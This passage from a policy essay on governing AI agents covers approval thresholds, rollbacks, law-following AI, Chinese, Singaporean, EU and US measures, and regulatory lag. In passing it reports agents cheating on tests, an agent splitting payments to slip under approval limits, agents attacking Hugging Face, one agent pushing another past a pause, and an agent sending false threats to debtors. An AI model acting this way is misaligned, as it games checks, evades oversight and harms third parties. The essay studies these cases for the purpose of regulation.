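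He also suggests that an agent could count its own actions and shut itself down. Agents cheated on tests over the summer, so it seems wiser to leave the counting to separate software that the agent can't change.

### Approval for particular actions

A legislature could require approval for particular actions, regardless of how many the agent has already taken. Ritchie and colleagues raise this as a possible safeguard for the UK. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, whereas an approval rule could cover any agent about to move money or delete records, whatever its official purpose.

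The list has to be short for people to take the approvals seriously. Suppose the garden centre's agent makes 120 payments a day. At a minute each, the manager would spend two hours approving them and would soon stop reading them. If she has to approve only payments over $5,000 and payments to new suppliers, she might get six requests a day and have time to phone a supplier she doesn't know.

However, an agent with solution autonomy might learn that smaller payments go through faster and split the $8,400 into two payments of $4,200. It could do this without meaning to deceive her. A weekly limit on total payments to each supplier would prevent this, though a list of dangerous actions is unlikely to include calendar entries.

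Sometimes people can be given time to undo an agent's action instead of having to approve it first. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which Chan wrote with another group of researchers, proposes "rollbacks", or ways to reverse an agent's actions. If the bank held large payments for a day, the manager could cancel one after lunch instead of having to catch it immediately. This works well for payments but not for the furniture shop's emails.

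### Agents that refuse to break the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and two co-authors argue that developers should build agents for high-stakes settings, especially government, that refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even when the people they work for order them to. A corrupt official normally needs the help of subordinates, some of whom may refuse. Agents that always obeyed would remove this check.

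Older proposals for rules that bind agents involved translating statutes into computer code, which works for a speed limit but not for words like "reasonable". O'Keefe and his co-authors reply that language models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts. They also propose that the law impose duties directly on agents without giving them rights. This might help with the Law Commission's example of an AI system that lies to investors. A court could ask whether the system itself had broken a duty, although legislators would still have to decide who pays.

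An agent can understand the law and still break it because it lacks a fact, such as the furniture shop's practice of never suing over small debts. The Hugging Face attack is a more worrying case, in which one agent paused and another told it to go ahead. A law-following agent has to keep refusing under pressure, and testers have to establish that it will do so when nobody is testing it.

It also matters whose law the agent follows. The same engineering that stops an agent from helping with an illegal search could stop it from helping to organise a banned protest. Chinese policy calls for built-in rules to keep agents lawful and for behaviour that fits "mainstream societal values". This risk is a good reason to keep the list of laws as narrow as O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest, though a government could still adopt a longer one.

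### What governments have adopted

Governments have taken up several of these ideas, mostly in documents that companies don't have to obey. In a working paper on thirteen instruments, the legal scholar Larry Catá Backer compares China's policy on agents with those of other governments and organisations. The abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China's Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026), lists only the EU's AI Act and a Japanese law as binding legislation. Backer warns that shared words such as "oversight" hide different aims, including market integrity in Singapore and party-state coordination in China.

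| Measure | Does it bind anyone? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| China's Implementation Opinions on Intelligent Agents (May 2026) | It directs officials; companies' duties depend on other laws and rules | Clear limits on what agents may decide; filing, testing and recalls in sensitive sectors |
| China's agent interconnection standards (June 2026) | No, they are guidance for companies that connect agents | Registration, identity codes, and checks by both agents before they interact |
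| Singapore's framework for agentic AI (January 2026, since revised) | No, it is voluntary for organisations that use agents | Limited access to tools and data, approval at important points, testing, and information for users |
| Work on agents by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | No, unless a law, regulator or contract adopts the results | Contributions to standards on security, identity and authorisation |

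Three Chinese government bodies issued the Opinions on 8 May, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Under the Opinions, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, officials are to sort decisions into those that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. Users keep the final say over all of them. The Opinions don't specify which decisions belong in each class, so it's unclear whether the garden centre's agent could pay for the pots.

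The Opinions address agents specifically, but their strictest measures depend on how an agent is used. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide where agents may work and can require filing, testing and recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. A general office agent could therefore act alone for weeks under the lighter rules, much as it can in the EU if its provider excludes high-risk uses.

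China's regulators also have an adoption target to meet. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official names privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as risks of agents, and cites a national goal of more than 70% adoption of agents and similar applications by 2027. Geopolitechs describes the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". The Opinions also promote the use of agents in government approvals and the courts. Backer finds that none of the instruments he examined adequately deals with agents that govern people instead of merely assisting officials.

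The identity standards followed on 26 June. They appear to be voluntary, because their number, GB/Z 185-2026, has the prefix China uses for technical guidance, while mandatory standards use plain GB. State television nevertheless described a unified system for all agents, according to *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”* (2026) says that registration providers verify an agent, give it a unique code and issue its credentials, and that the system supports suspension and revocation. This is close to Hadfield's registry, but without her penalties for businesses that fail to check. The Opinions support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, so a duty to check could come later in those sectors.

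Chinese companies have made promises of their own. In July, Baidu and other internet firms joined a pact on how agents handle personal information, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). In November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, issued a broader pact under the leadership of a state research institute. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight measures, which include trust systems and security but also faster deployment of agents in industry. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a standards body's report that identifies 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards.

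Singapore leaves more to the organisations that use agents, and HKU's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) contrasts this "bottom-up" approach with China's. Singapore's framework advises these organisations to choose which actions a human must approve, such as irreversible ones, and to check that the approvals are still meaningful. A company that ignores this advice breaks no rule, but a court might later treat the framework as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

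In the United States, NIST asked the public in January 2026 how to secure agents, and launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative the following month. Its cybersecurity centre also proposed a project on how to identify agents and control what they have authority to do. NIST can't make a bank or a wholesaler check these things. But a bank regulator might be able to require banks to follow a finished standard before they accept payment instructions from agents, possibly without a new Act of Congress.

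## Can lawmaking keep up with the technology?

Regulation of AI can lag in three ways. A legislature may take years to pass a law, companies may have years more before they must obey it, and once it applies, the authorities may not notice a violation for weeks. These lags need different remedies. Passing laws faster, for example, wouldn't have helped OpenAI notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

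### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argues that technologies are developing ever faster while legislatures, agencies and courts are, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some problems fall under outdated rules and others have no meaningful oversight. Legal scholars call this gap the pacing problem.

A law can go out of date even when lawmakers should have seen the change coming. In 1990 the US Congress set requirements for smoggy areas that grew tougher the further an area exceeded an ozone limit of 0.12 parts per million, averaged over one hour. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the limit and the way of measuring it, so the requirements no longer made sense, and a long legal fight followed. A statute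 that specifies a number of FLOP could easily have the same problem.

Passing rules sooner has its own drawback, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, people can still change a technology easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know more, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge wrote in a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. A legislator in 2021 could have restricted AI agents easily, because hardly any business relied on them, but would have had to guess what the agents would do.

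Collingridge thought control was still possible. Among other things, he recommended keeping several technical options available so that society never depends on one. For example, if a regulator withdraws a hospital's scheduling agent, the hospital can cope if it can switch to another model or back to human schedulers, but it will probably lobby against the withdrawal if it has dismissed its schedulers.

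*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, examines about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the dilemma makes regulation harder but doesn't prevent it. Regulators often started late and then caught up, as with car exhaust. They did better when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, or when a few competent organisations ran the dangerous equipment, as in aviation and nuclear power. They struggled with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities".

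That fairly describes general-purpose AI, but not every harm it causes. False threats from a furniture shop's agent are a familiar harm. An agent escaping from a laboratory is less familiar, though only a few companies train the most advanced models, which should make precautions easier to enforce. The article adds that catching up counts as success only if the damage isn't sudden or irreversible, which is a serious limitation when the harm is loss of control.

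### Eighty months in Europe

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Legislators then "scrambled", in CSIS's word, to cover generative models before the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its central duties, which cover high-risk systems, were due to start two years later. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that sorts CVs, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The Act took 39 months to go from proposal to entry into force, and it will be at least another 40 months before these duties start.

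Late technical standards caused much of the second delay. The Act's requirements are general, and companies want standards that translate them into specific procedures. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, according to a presentation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the duties were due to start. The presentation mentions the technical difficulty, the need for consensus among participants from more than 20 countries, and the many experts who were new to drafting standards.

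To save time, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC allowed themselves to skip the final formal vote if a draft did well in consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this exceptional measure, under which comments from the consultation must wait for the next version. They adopted a standard on quality management on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. The European Commission must still review a standard before companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the Act.

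The European Union's amending regulation also gives delays in setting up national authorities as a reason for the postponement. The Commission had proposed that the duties apply within six or 12 months of when it confirmed that the standards and other tools were ready. The Council and Parliament insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but if the standards are late again, legislators will have to let vague duties be enforced or pass another postponement. They published the current postponement only nine days before the old deadline.

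### What the arithmetic shows

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, gives a rough idea of how much AI changes during such a wait. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) recalls that its original data showed horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If a quantity doubles every d months, then over m months it grows by a factor of:

2^(m/d)

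From April 2021 to December 2027 is about 80 months, and 2^(80/7) is roughly 2,750. But METR's current estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is about 129 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and this makes an enormous difference:

| Assumed doubling time | Growth in 80 months |
|---|---|
| Seven months throughout | About 2,750-fold |
| Seven months until the end of 2022, then 129 days | About 130,000-fold |
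| 129 days throughout | About 480,000-fold |

The middle row fits METR's estimates best, but its exact figure is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the current doubling time runs from 104 to 158 days. Over 80 months, doubling every 158 days gives growth of about 44,000-fold, while doubling every 104 days gives about 11 million-fold. The table also extrapolates a year ahead, into a range where METR considers its measurements unreliable. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing.

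The EU's ban on inferring pupils' emotions applies however much models improve, so a 2,750-fold increase doesn't make a law 2,750 times more outdated. But the high-risk duties were drafted for a very different technology. If the best model of April 2021 could do tasks that take a person ten seconds, even the slowest growth in the table would bring that to nearly eight hours by December 2027. METR had already measured 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol by June 2026, counting its cheating as failure.

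American legislators have shown that they can draft faster. The Great American AI Act draft came out on 4 June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and its sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. At the current rate, horizons grow by about 30% in seven weeks. The sponsors also used the time well, extending some duties to laboratories with no revenue. But passing a bill is harder than introducing one, and the FRONTIER Act still isn't law. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act draft would take effect 18 months after enactment, and horizons would grow about 19-fold in that time at the current rate.

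### Noticing a breach

An agent can finish doing damage before anyone in authority hears about it. The furniture shop's agent took one night. OpenAI took about ten days to recognise its role in the Hugging Face attack, and outsiders took months to connect its agents to RubyGems.

If a national authority asks the EU's AI Office to act on an AI system that only the Office supervises, the Office should say within four months whether it will. That is nearly 50 times as long as OpenAI's agents spent on their 17,600 actions against Hugging Face. An urgent case would presumably get a quicker answer, but the deadline clearly wasn't written for emergencies.

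Continuous monitoring would shorten this lag if regulators had the people to do it. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure one model's time horizon, and its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a result. Ball observes that developers adjust their models' weights almost weekly. If five companies each updated one model every week, a regulator that spent two weeks testing each version would need ten teams working all year. Most updates are too small to need a full test, but deciding which ones need one also takes expertise.

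Legislators acknowledge the staff shortage more readily than they fund a solution. The EU's amending regulation calls for enough permanent, technically expert staff at the AI Office, but only in its preamble and subject to the usual budget process. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have created an Under Secretary for AI Security without appropriating any money for the post. A legislature can reduce the number of staff needed by requiring companies to monitor their own agents and report problems, but officials then depend on what the companies notice and choose to disclose.

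### Ways to save time

Legislators have several other ways to shorten the lags, and each has a price:

| Method | Where it saves time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Broad standards, such as "reasonable care", applied by existing regulators | Passing rules | Firms may not know what the standard requires until a regulator or court decides |
| Thresholds that an agency can amend | Updating rules | Officials decide who is covered, and companies find it harder to plan |
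| Codes of practice | Putting rules into effect | Companies help to write their own obligations, and some refuse to sign |
| Licensed private verifiers | Putting rules into effect and noticing breaches | Verifiers may want to please the companies that pay them |
| Expiry dates | Updating rules | Protection can lapse if legislators can't agree on a replacement |
| Continuous monitoring | Noticing breaches | Expert staff, and some loss of privacy |

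Broad standards are the quickest to apply to something new. The British consumer regulator, for example, published its guidance on AI agents in March 2026 without needing a new statute. But a standard that requires a furniture shop to treat debtors fairly doesn't specify how many debt letters one clerk may approve in an hour.

Amendable thresholds are useful because fixed ones become outdated. When the Biden administration chose a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado identifies Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first to do so. She wants Congress to have a federal testing centre write and update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. The EU already lets the Commission amend its threshold, though Parliament or the Council can veto a change. This power saves time only if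 officials use it, and they should give companies notice of changes because a company could start training a model under one rule and finish under another.

Codes of practice can be ready sooner than formal standards. The EU's code for general-purpose models came out in July 2025, a year before the standards bodies adopted their quality management standard. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry involvement in setting standards could weaken the limits on agents. Legislators can reduce this risk by letting regulators reject a weak code and impose their own rules, provided the regulators have the expertise to write them.

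Ball's private certifiers would go further, because the government would authorise several and let each try its own technical standards and compliance checks. In this form of regulatory market, private regulators sell oversight and the government supervises them. A private body could revise a test in weeks, without waiting for a legislature. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, makes a similar case in a statement on the FRONTIER Act published by Capitol Releases: "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won’t work." The two endorsements aren't independent, because Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his paper.

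Competition among verifiers could produce better tests, but it could also reward leniency, as Bullock fears with auditors. Ball includes safeguards against this, but officials need expertise to tell a good verifier from a lenient one. Building the market would also take time. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's blueprint for regulation relies on an industry of private assessors that would have to be created from scratch. Because Ball's plan would protect certified developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse, some victims would lose the right to sue those developers in exchange for oversight they didn't choose.

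An expiry date works only if the law changes when the date arrives. Congress has repeatedly let environmental statutes pass their reauthorisation dates while the rules stayed in force. The three-year limit on the ban on state laws in the draft Great American AI Act would have had more effect, because states would have regained their powers if Congress did nothing. The same design would be risky for a safety rule, because a deadlock in Congress would leave the public without the rule.

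### Are rules on use slower?

The EU's high-risk duties are use-based, and few AI rules have taken longer. But other rules on use have started quickly:

| Rule | What triggers it | Wait after entry into force or signature |
|---|---|---|
| General laws on fraud and discrimination | A person's or company's conduct | None; they predate AI agents |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute and, for most duties, revenue | 3 months |
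| EU ban on AI-made sexual images without consent | The use, or a system's foreseeable output | 4 months |
| EU's original bans, such as on inferring pupils' emotions | Use | 6 months |
| California's SB 947 on dismissals | Use | 9 months |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | The model's properties | 12 months |
| EU duties on stand-alone high-risk systems | Intended use | 40 months |

How soon a law can start depends on what it requires, rather than on what triggers it. A ban or a duty to publish a safety protocol can start within months, while a duty to demonstrate safety before sale first needs standards, assessors and authorities. A model-based law that required approval before release would need much the same preparation.

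Legislators acted quickly to ban sexual images. They added the ban to the law that postponed the high-risk duties, after what Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* calls the scandal involving Grok, xAI's chatbot. They reached agreement in May 2026, and the ban took effect on 2 December, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. It covers anyone who deliberately uses AI to make such images, as well as providers whose systems can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. A deployer whose system produces one by accident doesn't break the ban, so if an agent made one unprompted, the provider might be the only one responsible.

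Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed only one enacted law in the United States that December, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. New rules on use can also stall. In August, the tracker (Steptoe, 2026) showed that a bill against using AI to impersonate people for fraud had not moved past introduction. The delay matters less than it would for rules on training models, because defrauding someone with an AI-generated voice was already a crime.

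General laws therefore avoid the first two lags wherever they already cover the harm and somebody is legally responsible for it. They don't help regulators detect the harm sooner. A regulator enforcing a decades-old ban on false threats would still have learned of the furniture shop's emails only after debtors had received them.
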